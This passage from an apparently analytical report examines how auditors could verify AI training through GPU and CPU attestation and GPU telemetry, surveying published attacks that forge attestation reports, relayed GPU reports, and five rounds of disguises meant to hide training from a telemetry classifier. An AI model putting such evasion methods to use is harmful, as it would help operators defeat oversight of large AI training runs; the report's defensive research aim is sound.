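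CENSUS found that a valid GPU report doesn't prove that the driver is genuine. NVIDIA's list of fields includes the driver's version and several checks on a "driver" reference file. Those checks cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, though a reader could easily assume they cover the driver itself. A tampered driver could load the correct firmware, get a valid GPU report, and then interfere with the exchange of keys. To rule this out, the auditor needs a measurement of the driver from the CPU's side.

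The CPU's report has a similar structure to the GPU's. On the Intel machines in the test, it contained hashes of Intel's own protection software and of the virtual machine's initial firmware, plus four registers that accumulate hashes of whatever loads later. It also had 64 bytes that the virtual machine could fill as it liked. CENSUS used that free space to join the two reports:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program inside the virtual machine.
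2. The server creates a new key and certificate, puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the free space, and returns the signed CPU report.
3. The client checks the signature, the measurements, the nonce and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and accepts only that certificate, so it knows that it is talking to the virtual machine it has just checked.
5. Over this connection, the server requests a report from the GPU with a new nonce and passes on NVIDIA's verdict.
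6. The client checks the verdict and uploads its job.

In this procedure the server chooses the GPU's nonce. The client's confidence that the GPU report is fresh therefore depends on the server program and, in turn, on the CPU measurements that cover it.

Intel offers a service that combines the CPU and GPU reports automatically. It checks the CPU report, has the GPU report checked, and returns one signed result covering both. The service didn't work on Google Cloud when CENSUS ran its tests, so the testers combined the reports by hand. They warn that a client who accepts the combined result without comparing it with the original report is trusting Intel's service instead of the hardware. During the tests, they found a bug in the service that illustrated this danger and reported it to Intel.

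Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU in one result don't automatically show that the two belong to the same machine. An operator might pass the auditor's request to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return its answer. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, wrote that one of the challenges they had met was binding separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can relay or substitute a report.

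### From the machine to the job

The CPU report can help an auditor learn which job ran, because it covers software the operator chose. Suppose an operator agrees to run its training only from a particular disk image, a file containing the operating system, driver and training program. A reviewer the auditor trusts reads the source code, builds the image and calculates the hashes a CPU should report after starting it. If the hashes in the CPU report match, the machine started with the software the reviewer read.

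CENSUS tested how well outsiders can calculate such hashes in advance. The testers took a standard Ubuntu image, bundled the core of the operating system with its start-up files and settings, and ran it on Google Cloud. One of the four registers matched their prediction. They didn't calculate another in advance because events during start-up make it harder to predict. A Google tool reproduced the hash of the virtual machine's initial firmware, but Google hadn't published the source code, so the testers could confirm which firmware ran but couldn't read its code. Intel's protection software was harder to check than the firmware because nobody outside Intel could rebuild it and compare the hash. The testers were able to rebuild the program that signs the CPU report, using its published source code, and got the same hash.

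How much a matching hash shows about a machine's work depends on which programs the image allows to run. Anyone with access to an ordinary Ubuntu machine can start any program, so proof that a machine started Ubuntu is almost no evidence of what it did later. For an audit, the image would have to either refuse every program except the reviewed one or contain a reviewed launcher that hashes each program before running it and puts the hash in a later report. The procedure that CENSUS used does neither, since the job arrives after all the checks. That is fine for a customer who wrote the job, but an auditor who didn't write it learns nothing about it from the checks.

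The hash of a training program also doesn't identify the data or settings that the operator gives it. The program would have to record those and sign the record. Ansari suggests that such software might also attest to the result of a safety test, but cites an earlier assessment that detailed checks of a workload were not yet possible without looking at the customer's code or data.

It also matters who controls the computer outside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's documentation now describes three ways to deploy confidential computing. Two of them, virtual machines and containers (packages that hold a program together with the files it needs), isolate the job from the host's software. The third, "bare metal", is for AI companies that run dedicated machines in somebody else's data centre. It keeps the data centre's owner out but relies on the AI company's own administrators and host software being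 trustworthy, which an auditor checking that company can't assume.

### What outside researchers found

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, used a server with AMD CPUs and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU at a time to a confidential virtual machine. They altered the open part of NVIDIA's driver to log its traffic, and intercepted calls from the closed part to an encryption library. They could not look inside the GPU, so some of their account is inference. NVIDIA has named two different security processors as the source of the attestation report, one in a talk and the other in its patents. Gu and colleagues consider the discrepancy harmless because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, but a foreign government might be more concerned about not knowing which one signs the evidence.

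One experiment tested the firewall that is meant to block the host's access to a GPU in confidential mode. The researchers read the 16-megabyte address range that a host uses to control an H100, four bytes at a time. On a GPU in ordinary mode, about 8 per cent of the reads returned data. In confidential mode only 0.02 per cent did, and nearly all the others returned zero. The firewall evidently works, but 1,042 addresses stayed readable, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain what they are for.

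The researchers also found small leaks. The GPU and the driver encrypt the content of their commands but leave the headers readable, and the length of a message can reveal the type of command. Among 4,394 data transfers that the researchers timed, the largest took noticeably longer than the small ones, so an observer could estimate how much data was moving. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA. These weaknesses threaten the operator's secrets more than the auditor's conclusions, because the researchers did not try to forge a report in any of the experiments.

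CENSUS, a security company based in Athens, similarly found that the attestation steps generally worked as intended but depended too much on trusting the vendors. Its most serious example concerns Intel. According to the testers, Intel can derive the private key that certifies each CPU's signing key, so it could sign an altered CPU report that would pass every check. CENSUS thinks this unlikely, which may be enough assurance for most commercial customers. But in an audit between rival states, the auditor would have to assume the honesty of a second American company besides NVIDIA.

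A newer NVIDIA driver than the one in the installation guide crashed the virtual machine. An auditor therefore can't simply require the latest software, and has to track which versions work together.

Neither study tested attacks by an owner who takes the hardware apart. NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and an operator can spend as long as it likes attacking its own GPUs. The CPU side is also a weak point. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their work, notes that researchers have found flaws in both Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, and that breaking into the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

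### How many GPUs attestation covers

NVIDIA's white paper of August 2025 lists confidential computing modes for more than one GPU on both Hopper and Blackwell, and Intel's documentation of June 2026 lists attestation of several GPUs for both generations. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that confidential computing did not yet work with more than one GPU, citing an earlier study by Petrie and colleagues, but this was already out of date. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested in 2025 did not support it.

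As of early December 2026, NVIDIA's documents describe the following:

| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between the GPUs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs and 4 switches in one server | Not encrypted | Nertney and Mandakolathur; NVIDIA |
| Blackwell (B200) | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted | Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack | Inside the protected area | NVIDIA |

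The entry for Rubin comes from a product page, and no independent examination like the two of the H100 has confirmed it yet. On Hopper, the lack of encryption between GPUs is a weakness for an audit, because somebody with access to the links inside the server could read or change what the GPUs send one another while all eight continued to produce valid reports.

A batch of reports differs from a protected group because each report covers only one GPU. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request and returns an overall pass or fail, plus a result for each GPU. An auditor could collect reports from a cluster of 20,000 GPUs in 2,500 such requests. Even if every report were valid, the auditor would still not know which servers had worked together on one model.

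Ansari's practical conclusion therefore still holds for the largest runs. Even with Rubin, 20,000 GPUs would fill about 278 racks, and the auditor would need evidence about the connections between the racks. NVIDIA is working on this. In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson presented a solution for several connected machines, and said it was a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system. They also reported that NVIDIA was extending attestation to fleet-wide monitoring and to reports sent through a separate management channel.

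### Eight valid reports from a hall of 1,000 GPUs

Suppose an operator has a hall with 1,000 H100s and sends an auditor eight GPU reports. Each report contains the auditor's nonce, passes every check and has a different device identifier. If nobody has extracted a key from a chip, the auditor can conclude that at least eight genuine NVIDIA GPUs of the reported model exist, and that their measured firmware and settings matched NVIDIA's reference values when they answered.

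The auditor can't yet say that the eight GPUs are in the hall. The reports contain no location, and a GPU in another country could have answered over the network. An inspector would have to match the identifiers to chips in the racks, or the auditor would need a separate location check.

If the operator picked the eight GPUs, the auditor can conclude nothing about the other 992, because the operator would naturally pick GPUs in good order. If the auditor drew the eight at random from a reliable list, the formula for sampling chips applies. If 100 of the 1,000 GPUs had altered firmware, eight random picks would miss all of them with probability 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. Even with 310 altered GPUs, there would be a 5 per cent chance of eight clean reports. But requests cost much less than inspectors' visits, so the auditor could request reports from all 1,000 GPUs in 125 batches of eight.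 Any GPU that could not produce a report would then need an explanation.

At the throughput assumed earlier, 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second for each GPU, the 992 unexamined GPUs could perform about 1.25×10^25 FLOP in a year, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The eight with valid reports could perform only about 10^23, less than 1 per cent of the hall's total.

The reports also don't show whether the eight GPUs were training models, serving users or standing idle, and they describe only a single moment. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset, but an operator can reset a GPU at any time. The operator could turn confidential mode off, run a job for a week, and turn the mode back on before the auditor's next request.

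If a CPU report from the same server matched a reviewed image that runs only one training program, the auditor could say that this program controlled the eight GPUs when the reports were made. This assumes that the GPUs were attached to that server and that nobody had broken into the virtual machine. The statement could cover a whole week only if the reviewed program kept its own signed record of the run, including any interruption. The auditor would still know nothing about the jobs on the other 992 GPUs, even if each had also returned a valid GPU report.

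## Security research on attestation: what failed and what still holds

In the example of the eight GPUs, the auditor's most useful conclusion was that one reviewed training program controlled them. That conclusion depended on the report from the server's CPU. Since September 2025, several research teams have shown that someone with physical possession of a server can produce false CPU reports that pass every check.

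### The operator holds the machine

Customers who rent machines for confidential computing mainly want protection from the provider's software and administrators. Guards and locks keep strangers away from the hardware, and a provider caught opening the servers it rents out would lose its reputation. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a proposal for tying attestation reports to a particular cloud company, relies on that incentive.

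In an audit, the party that physically controls the servers also has a reason to cheat. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, adds that a state might get access to the hardware before it is installed or have leverage over the chip makers. Unlike a data thief, the operator already knows its own data and models, and it needs a valid signature on a false statement. An attack that only exposes data therefore matters less to an auditor, unless it exposes a signing key.

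Chip makers don't promise to protect against an owner who physically attacks the hardware. Intel states that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and AMD also excludes physical attacks. Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat this technology should cover. The exclusion is defensible for a customer whose provider guards the building well, but it leaves an auditor with very little assurance. Some auditing designs have the same gap. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving properties of AI models through attestation, excludes both physical attacks and swapped GPUs.

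### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Most published attacks target Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which support confidential virtual machines, or Intel's older SGX, which protects single programs.

- Battering RAM (2025) needed physical access to a server with DDR4 memory, an older type, and removed the assurance that nobody could alter data protected by SGX or SEV-SNP, as The Hacker News reported.
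- WireTap (2025) needed physical access to a DDR4 server and removed the assurance that a valid SGX report came from a genuine protected program.
- TEE.fail (2025), which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, summarise, needed physical access and control of the operating system on a server with current DDR5 memory, and removed the assurance that a valid TDX report came from a protected machine.
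- DDRop (September 2026), by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, needed one brief visit to the server and control of its software, and removed the assurance that the software hash in a genuine TDX report was true.
- *Mior* (2026) needed only control of the host's software and removed the assurance that a valid SEV-SNP report was true.
- *SKYFALL* (2026) needed only privileged software on the host and removed the assurance that data inside an AMD confidential virtual machine stayed secret.

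Cost wouldn't deter an operator with thousands of GPUs. The equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list parts worth $159. The Hacker News (October 2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

Chip makers have treated physical and software attacks differently. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation plans, for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in current CPUs. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* mentions advisories from Intel and AMD but none from NVIDIA, although the attack also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

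AMD gave SKYFALL an entry in the public register of security flaws. After *TDXRay* (2026) showed that a malicious host could infer data from Intel's confidential virtual machines, Intel advised programmers to follow its existing guidance. An auditor can reasonably expect vendors to provide fixes or advice for software attacks, but has to deal with physical attacks some other way.

### If a signing key leaks

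An operator who has extracted the signing key of one CPU can write a report on any computer, insert whatever hashes the auditor hopes to see, and sign it. The auditor's nonce doesn't help, because the forger can include it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by a developer at Ritual (a blockchain company that uses TEEs), the TEE.fail team forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

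The auditor usually won't know when the key leaked, so older reports from that CPU also become doubtful, except those the auditor received while someone trustworthy still had custody of the server.

One leaked key can do only limited damage, because each key belongs to one CPU and an Intel report contains an identifier for that CPU. An auditor who has a list of the operator's CPUs would notice if reports for two servers contained the same identifier. To forge reports for 100 servers, the operator would need about 100 keys. But according to the forum post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes per key, or 25 hours for all 100, so this limit offers little protection unless something else keeps the operator away from the hardware.

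The keys that chip makers use to certify their chips are far more sensitive. Gloria Z points out that an operator with one of these keys could produce valid reports without having a chip, and so present any number of machines that don't exist.

### If the GPU report comes from another machine

None of the attacks listed above extracted a key from a GPU, and TEE.fail passed NVIDIA's check without doing so. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own while running jobs without any protection. An operator could similarly keep a few properly configured GPUs to answer the auditor and run its actual workloads on others.

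Device identifiers make this harder to do on a large scale. An auditor who demands 1,000 different identifiers within a short time forces the operator to have 1,000 genuine GPUs somewhere. The auditor still doesn't know what those GPUs were doing or for whom.

Connections between machines have a related weakness. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to the encrypted connection that carries it. With all seven, a client could check a legitimate server and still send its data to a malicious one.

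The table sets out which claims the auditor could still make. The last column is hypothetical.

| Claim | CPU key leaked, or CPU report contains a false hash | GPU report comes from another machine | GPU key leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine GPU of the stated model exists | Holds | Holds | Shows only that it once existed |
| The GPU's firmware and settings matched NVIDIA's list | Holds | Holds for the GPU that answered | Fails |
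| The server started the reviewed software | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| The reviewed software controlled this GPU | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The first column assumes that the auditor chose the GPU's nonce and checked NVIDIA's signature directly. In the procedure that CENSUS tested, a program on the server chose the nonce and passed on NVIDIA's verdict. If someone forged the CPU report for that program, the auditor could not rely on the GPU evidence either.

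In the hall of 1,000 GPUs, the auditor could therefore still conclude that at least eight genuine GPUs with the expected firmware existed, but could no longer support the statement about the training program.

### Repairing the report

The first remedy is to bind the CPU and GPU reports together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the current arrangement, in which encryption protects the link between the two chips and the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. This protects the link as long as both ends are genuine, but an operator with a leaked CPU key can impersonate the CPU. If the GPU also signed the identity of its CPU, the auditor could compare both with an inventory, but that would still depend on the GPU's key being secure.

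Researchers have also looked for ways to identify a GPU without the manufacturer's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small differences in timing to recognise an individual GPU, and adds a check on its network location. The method is for people who rent consumer graphics cards, for which NVIDIA's attestation isn't available. An auditor would need to know how well it resists an owner who deliberately changes the timing.

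Revoking a leaked key is easy once somebody knows about the leak, but a careful operator won't reveal it. Revocation also doesn't fix the weakness that exposed the key. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process in which everyone concerned installs updated components so that reports can be trusted again. That works when an update can fix the flaw, but after a physical attack, an operator who still holds the server could extract the replacement key in the same way. If the auditor responded by rejecting every CPU of the affected generations, honest operators would lose their evidence too.

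Better memory protection would address the cause, at least in new CPUs. Chuang and colleagues explain that early SGX had stronger protection but could cover at most 512 megabytes, and that Intel gave up some of that protection to cover a terabyte. The researchers consider achieving both an open research problem. The property missing in DDRop is freshness, the assurance that memory contains the latest data and not an older version.

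Intel already offers an optional, stronger integrity mode that prevents an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, it would not stop an attacker from forging the software hash of a virtual machine that the attacker runs. The mode therefore helps a cloud customer more than an auditor, because an operator under audit runs the virtual machine being checked.

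### Protecting the hardware

A sealed enclosure could detect an intruder or disable the machine. In November 2026, AMD announced chips with a built-in protective layer that prevents them from starting if someone tampers with or removes it. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* gives the first half of 2028 as the production date. The chips are for embedded systems, such as defence and networking equipment. AMD says customers who want this level of security today usually build their own enclosures, which takes specialist staff and risks costly redesigns.

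The AMD layer shields the chip, but the physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 targeted the server's memory. To stop them, an enclosure would have to contain the CPU and its memory as well as the GPU. Technicians would then have to break the seal to replace a faulty memory module, so either the auditor would have to attend repairs or the operator would have to replace the whole unit.

Guarding the building is the most practical remedy for a cloud customer. The forum post says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. It is difficult, however, to show a remote customer that the server is inside such a building. *Proof of Cloud* would combine the CPU report with a second signed report that identifies the host as the cloud company's. Intel has published a standard that lets a company sign a statement that it controls a particular CPU, though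 according to the forum post the tools had not yet shipped.

These statements provide little assurance if the company under audit signs them. The auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, would have to guard the site or at least control access to it. An industry group, also called Proof of Cloud, has people confirm in person where individual CPUs are, but according to the forum post, this is unlikely to work for large numbers of them. In an agreement between states, the guards would also have to answer to someone other than the host government, which could otherwise order them to let its engineers in.

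Random inspection needs fewer people. At the throughput assumed earlier, an operator needs about 790 GPUs to do 10^25 FLOP in a year. In a cluster of 20,000 GPUs with eight to a server, those GPUs occupy 99 of the 2,500 servers, or about 4 per cent. By the sampling formula, 114 inspections give a 99 per cent chance of visiting at least one of those servers. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the operator needs about 990 servers, and ten inspections are enough.

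These figures assume that an inspector recognises a tampered server on sight. If the operator has restored the server after stealing its key, there may be no visible sign of tampering, so inspectors would need to seal the servers before the operator first uses them. An inspector can expose borrowed GPUs more easily, by connecting to the server directly and comparing its chips' identifiers with those in earlier reports.

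### Could commercial demand pay for it?

Gloria Z wrote the June 2026 analysis as a fellow of the Technical Governance program at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches extreme risks from AI. The analysis doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views. It starts with products by Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil that let people use an AI model without the company seeing their messages. Before sending a message, the user's app checks an attestation report from the server. Outsiders can inspect the code or a public log of its releases to confirm that the attested software keeps messages private.

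An auditor could run the same check with different requirements, such as that the software apply safety filters or keep a tamper-evident record of the computing resources it used. Gloria Z argues that companies already have a financial reason to build most of this, because without it they cannot sell private AI. Governments would then add a checklist to existing technology instead of forcing companies to develop it at a loss.

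There is good evidence that vendors fund security work because customers demand it. Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* describes a five-month joint review in 2025, after which Intel patched five vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel was concentrating on TDX and extending it for cloud and AI customers. The security firm Trail of Bits also audited WhatsApp's system. Its main concern was settings that change how the software behaves but are missing from the measured hash, and a government auditor would have to look for such settings too.

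The argument is much weaker for physical attacks. Two of the main CPU makers have declined to fix them, although they sell to these same customers. The blockchain companies had an even stronger reason to want better chips, since some of them let strangers join their networks with only a valid attestation report. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either began restricting who could join or already did so. They relied on trusted sites and operators, which was quicker than waiting for new hardware. Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little from resisting extreme adversaries.

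The products also run finished models for users, while rules on compute mostly concern training. A company that trains a model on its own cluster has no customer who needs proof of what the cluster is doing. Commercial demand may therefore lead to the software, reviews and better links between chips, but governments would probably have to pay for tamper resistance and evidence about training.

### Is auditing the hardware the largest problem?

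Gloria Z also argues that hardware auditability is the biggest remaining problem. Outsiders cannot easily check the chip's design, whether the factory followed it, or who has had access to the keys. Gu and colleagues support this claim with their finding that the complexity of NVIDIA's system makes its security guarantees harder to reason about.

But hidden designs did not cause the main failures of 2025 and 2026. Intel had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and AMD's technical documents also excluded physical attacks. Open designs help people find flaws, but someone still has to pay to fix them. An auditor with full access to the designs could have predicted the problem but would still have had to either accept the reports or reject them.

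How much hardware auditability matters also depends on the auditor. An auditor that trusts NVIDIA and Intel would worry more about what the operator does to the servers. For a rival state that doesn't trust them, Gloria Z's ranking seems right, because seals and guards at the data centre can't protect against a manufacturer that signs false certificates.

Open designs such as OpenTitan don't let outsiders verify that the factory built the chip as designed. Researchers are working on ways to image a finished chip without destroying it. They are also working on chips that derive their key from tiny physical variations, so that the manufacturer never has to store a key. The forum post describes the work on key derivation as a four-year programme.

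Even if everyone could inspect the chip, another problem that Gloria Z also lists as unsolved would remain. The software that manages a server can start a second virtual machine next to the attested one, and neither can detect the other, so every report from the declared machines could be genuine while undeclared work runs beside them. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and 1 per cent of that capacity goes to undeclared work. That share reaches 10^24 FLOP, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days at full speed, or 290 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

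## Laboratory tests of the GPU's own readings

Undeclared work beside an attested machine doesn't change the attestation reports, but it uses power and memory, which sensors in the GPU measure. On NVIDIA's chips, software can request these readings, called telemetry, through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). The readings don't include a model's weights or data, so an operator could share them without revealing trade secrets. If training leaves a recognisable trace in the readings, an auditor could use them to tell what kind of job the GPU is running, which the attestation report doesn't show.

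Rahman and Tajdari, of MIRI and the University of Virginia, published a test of this idea in June 2026. They first tried to recognise undisguised training, then spent five rounds disguising training and trying to detect it.

### Recognising honest training

They recorded nine readings once a second: processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the traffic to and from the rest of the server. The data cover 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. The paper reports 162 different workloads in its text, but one of its tables adds up to only 149. Of the runs, 867 were training, including 421 in which the training was disguised. Another 352 were inference, such as running language models and speech recognition. The other 185 included scientific simulations,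 cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into 30-second windows and described each window with 166 numbers, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They classified the windows with a random forest, a collection of decision trees (400 in this case) built from labelled examples. Each tree classifies a window through a series of yes-or-no checks on its numbers, and the forest counts each tree's result as a vote. To keep the test fair, they put all the windows from each run into either the examples or the test.

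The forest correctly classified 98.2 per cent of windows as training or not training. It identified 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

The method also transferred to unfamiliar chips. When the forest was trained on examples from eight GPU models, it was more than 99 per cent accurate on the ninth, whichever model was held out. Its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 per cent when the examples came from a single consumer GPU. An auditor would therefore need examples from varied hardware, but not necessarily from the operator's own model of GPU.

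A smaller study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, supports the idea that training has a recognisable rhythm. It fitted a detector only to power traces from training Llama models on a single GPU. The detector placed the training of Qwen, a different family of language models, close to those traces, and placed inference and the training of an image model further away. BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary.

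Rahman and Tajdari also checked the GPU's power sensor by comparing NVML readings with a plug-in power meter during 49 workloads on one desktop computer. For ordinary work, each extra watt in the NVML readings corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the wall, so the sensor is reasonably accurate if nobody interferes with it. Some disguises used the CPU heavily, which raised power use outside the GPU to between 180 and 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific jobs. That difference can be detected with a meter at the wall but not through NVML.

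### Five rounds of disguises

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari invented new ways to disguise training, measured how many got past the existing classifier, and retrained it with the new examples. They tried 20 families of disguise. For each family, they also trained a classifier on the other families and tested it on that one. The fifth round was a white-box test, in which the party trying to deceive the classifier knows how it works.

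| Round | Class of disguise | Detection by the previous classifier | Detection after retraining, with the tested family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Training spread over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
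| 5 | White-box disguises | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. For disguises it hadn't seen, the average detection rate was 95.2 per cent without the two white-box families and 92.2 per cent with them.

Those averages weight each family equally, but an operator would choose the disguise that works best. The lowest detection rate was 59 per cent outside the white-box round and 43 per cent within it. The last column also somewhat overstates detection, because the classifier had usually been trained on related disguises. An auditor facing a new kind of disguise would get results closer to those in the third column, where the previous classifier missed about half of the third-round attempts. Retraining also requires labelled examples of the new disguise. Rahman and Tajdari had them because they acted as both operator and auditor,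 but a real operator wouldn't supply any.

The disguise with the 43 per cent detection rate used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that adjusts an existing model by training only a small set of added weights. LoRA is a poor substitute for training a large model from scratch, so this result matters less for a rule aimed at the largest runs than for a rule on modifying existing models, for instance with dangerous biological data.

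### Does the energy cost give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari expect detection to have the advantage in the long run, because training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. An operator can spread that energy out over time or train less, but can't eliminate it without giving up the weight updates.

This is sound for a fixed number of tokens, but none of the nine readings shows how many tokens the GPU processed. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of GPU power recordings, defines energy per token as

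e = E ÷ N

where E is the energy used over an interval and N is the number of tokens. Suppose a GPU draws 600 watts for 30 seconds, which is 18,000 joules. The operator says that it served 90,000 tokens at 0.2 joules each. But the same energy would also cover training on 30,000 tokens at 0.6 joules each. (These costs per token are made up for illustration.) The auditor can work out E from the power readings but needs N from somewhere else, such as customers' bills or the volume of answers leaving the building.

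Even a correct token count can mislead, because for inference *LLM-PowerTrace* counts only the tokens that a model generates. A service that reads long documents and writes short summaries would use a lot of energy per counted token even if its operator were honest.

Power readings alone are not enough to distinguish training from other work either. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), which models the electricity use of data centres, describes GPUs moving between a few distinct power levels during inference, from idle to full load. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap between training and other jobs when they compared how much arithmetic each job does per byte fetched from memory. Of 286 non-training configurations they examined on an H100, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

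This is why Rahman and Tajdari used patterns over time. The version of their classifier meant for deployment first decides whether a job is AI at all, then separates training from inference. The second stage ignores absolute power levels and relies on the shape and rhythm of the readings, although they added a measure of cumulative energy to help with the third round's disguises. But by their description, this stage still depends mostly on patterns that an operator can change, and only the energy use is physically unavoidable.

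The energy argument still holds in part, because a disguise that uses up capacity makes training more expensive. If a disguise left only a tenth of each GPU's capacity for training, the 145-day run on 20,000 GPUs from the earlier example would take about four years. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such disguises would be uneconomic for the largest models. That seems plausible for a company racing its competitors, but a government with a military purpose might be willing to pay, and the extra cost could be trivial for a small fine-tuning job. Rahman and Tajdari leave the question of how much a white-box disguise slows training to later work.

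### False alarms among 10,000 GPUs

A false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent sounds low until an auditor applies it to a large data centre. Suppose that a hall has 10,000 GPUs and none of them is training. A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so the classifier would make

10,000 × 2,880 = 28.8 million

decisions a day. At 3.06 per cent, about 880,000 of them would be false flags.

If 1 per cent of the windows contained training, the classifier would raise about 285,000 correct flags and 872,000 false ones a day, so about three flags in four would be wrong. In the laboratory, 97 per cent of the flags were right, but judging by the published rates, a little over half of the test windows contained training, a share that few auditors looking for a hidden run would see.

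An auditor could try to reduce false alarms by combining windows, investigating a GPU only if the classifier flagged more than half of its 120 windows in an hour. If the errors were random, a GPU that wasn't training would average fewer than four flags an hour and one that was training would average about 119, so the auditor would almost never confuse the two.

But the errors are probably not random, because an inference job that looks like training in one window is likely to look like training in the next. When Rahman and Tajdari lengthened the windows from 15 seconds to two minutes, accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 per cent. Random noise should have averaged out over the longer windows, raising accuracy.

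In the extreme case, the classifier would flag 3.06 per cent of the GPUs all day and never flag the others. Combining windows would then reduce 880,000 flags to a list of 306 GPUs, which inspectors could work through. Watching those GPUs for longer would never clear them, so the auditor would need different evidence, such as a look at the program or a rerun of part of the job.

The false-alarm rate in a real hall could also be higher or lower than 3.06 per cent. The classifier was nearly perfect on new runs of undisguised jobs when it had examples from the same GPU model, so examples of an operator's normal work might remove many of the false alarms. But an operator who supplies the examples could label some disguised training as inference. The tests also didn't include inference for many users at once, which takes up much of the capacity at a company with a popular chatbot, so the results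 don't show how often the classifier would mistake such inference for training.

Combining windows also makes part-time training easier to miss. A rule that requires flags in more than half of the windows would miss GPUs that train for a tenth of the day. Across 10,000 GPUs, that is 1,000 GPU-years of training every year, or about 1.3×10^25 FLOP at the throughput assumed earlier, which is above the EU's threshold. The auditor could lower the share of flagged windows that triggers an investigation, but would then have to investigate more GPUs whose operators are honest.

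Another approach is to model only the operator's declared work and flag anything that departs from it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) does this with measurements from outside the chip.

### Three guarantees the hardware must give

These results all assume that the readings are real. That is a fair assumption when a cloud provider checks a tenant, and the provider could use such a classifier on its own GPUs today. The classifier would also help catch tenants who split a training run among several providers, since each provider first has to recognise its own part as training.

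An operator that owns the GPUs could simply invent the readings. To rule this out, Rahman and Tajdari ask for three guarantees from the hardware:

1. **Untampered readings.** The monitor must get the sensor values from a source that the operator's software cannot alter.
2. **A signed channel.** A key held in the hardware must sign the readings on their way to the auditor, with a nonce to stop the operator from replaying an old recording of permitted work.
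3. **Attested monitoring software.** The auditor must be able to check that the operator hasn't replaced the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

If the first two fail, a better classifier doesn't help. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a replayed recording of permitted work looks exactly like permitted work, and they use a probe outside the chip instead of the GPU's own readings.

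Current products don't provide all of these guarantees, since NVIDIA's signed report doesn't cover power or utilisation. The third guarantee is closest to existing technology, because an operator could run the monitor inside a confidential virtual machine and let the auditor check its hash. But an operator with a stolen CPU signing key could run a different classifier and still present the expected hash.

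Rahman and Tajdari say that their work turns detecting training into a hardware security problem. That is partly right, since the hardware would make the readings trustworthy, but the auditor would still have to deal with the false alarms and the white-box disguises.

### When the operator has a copy of the classifier

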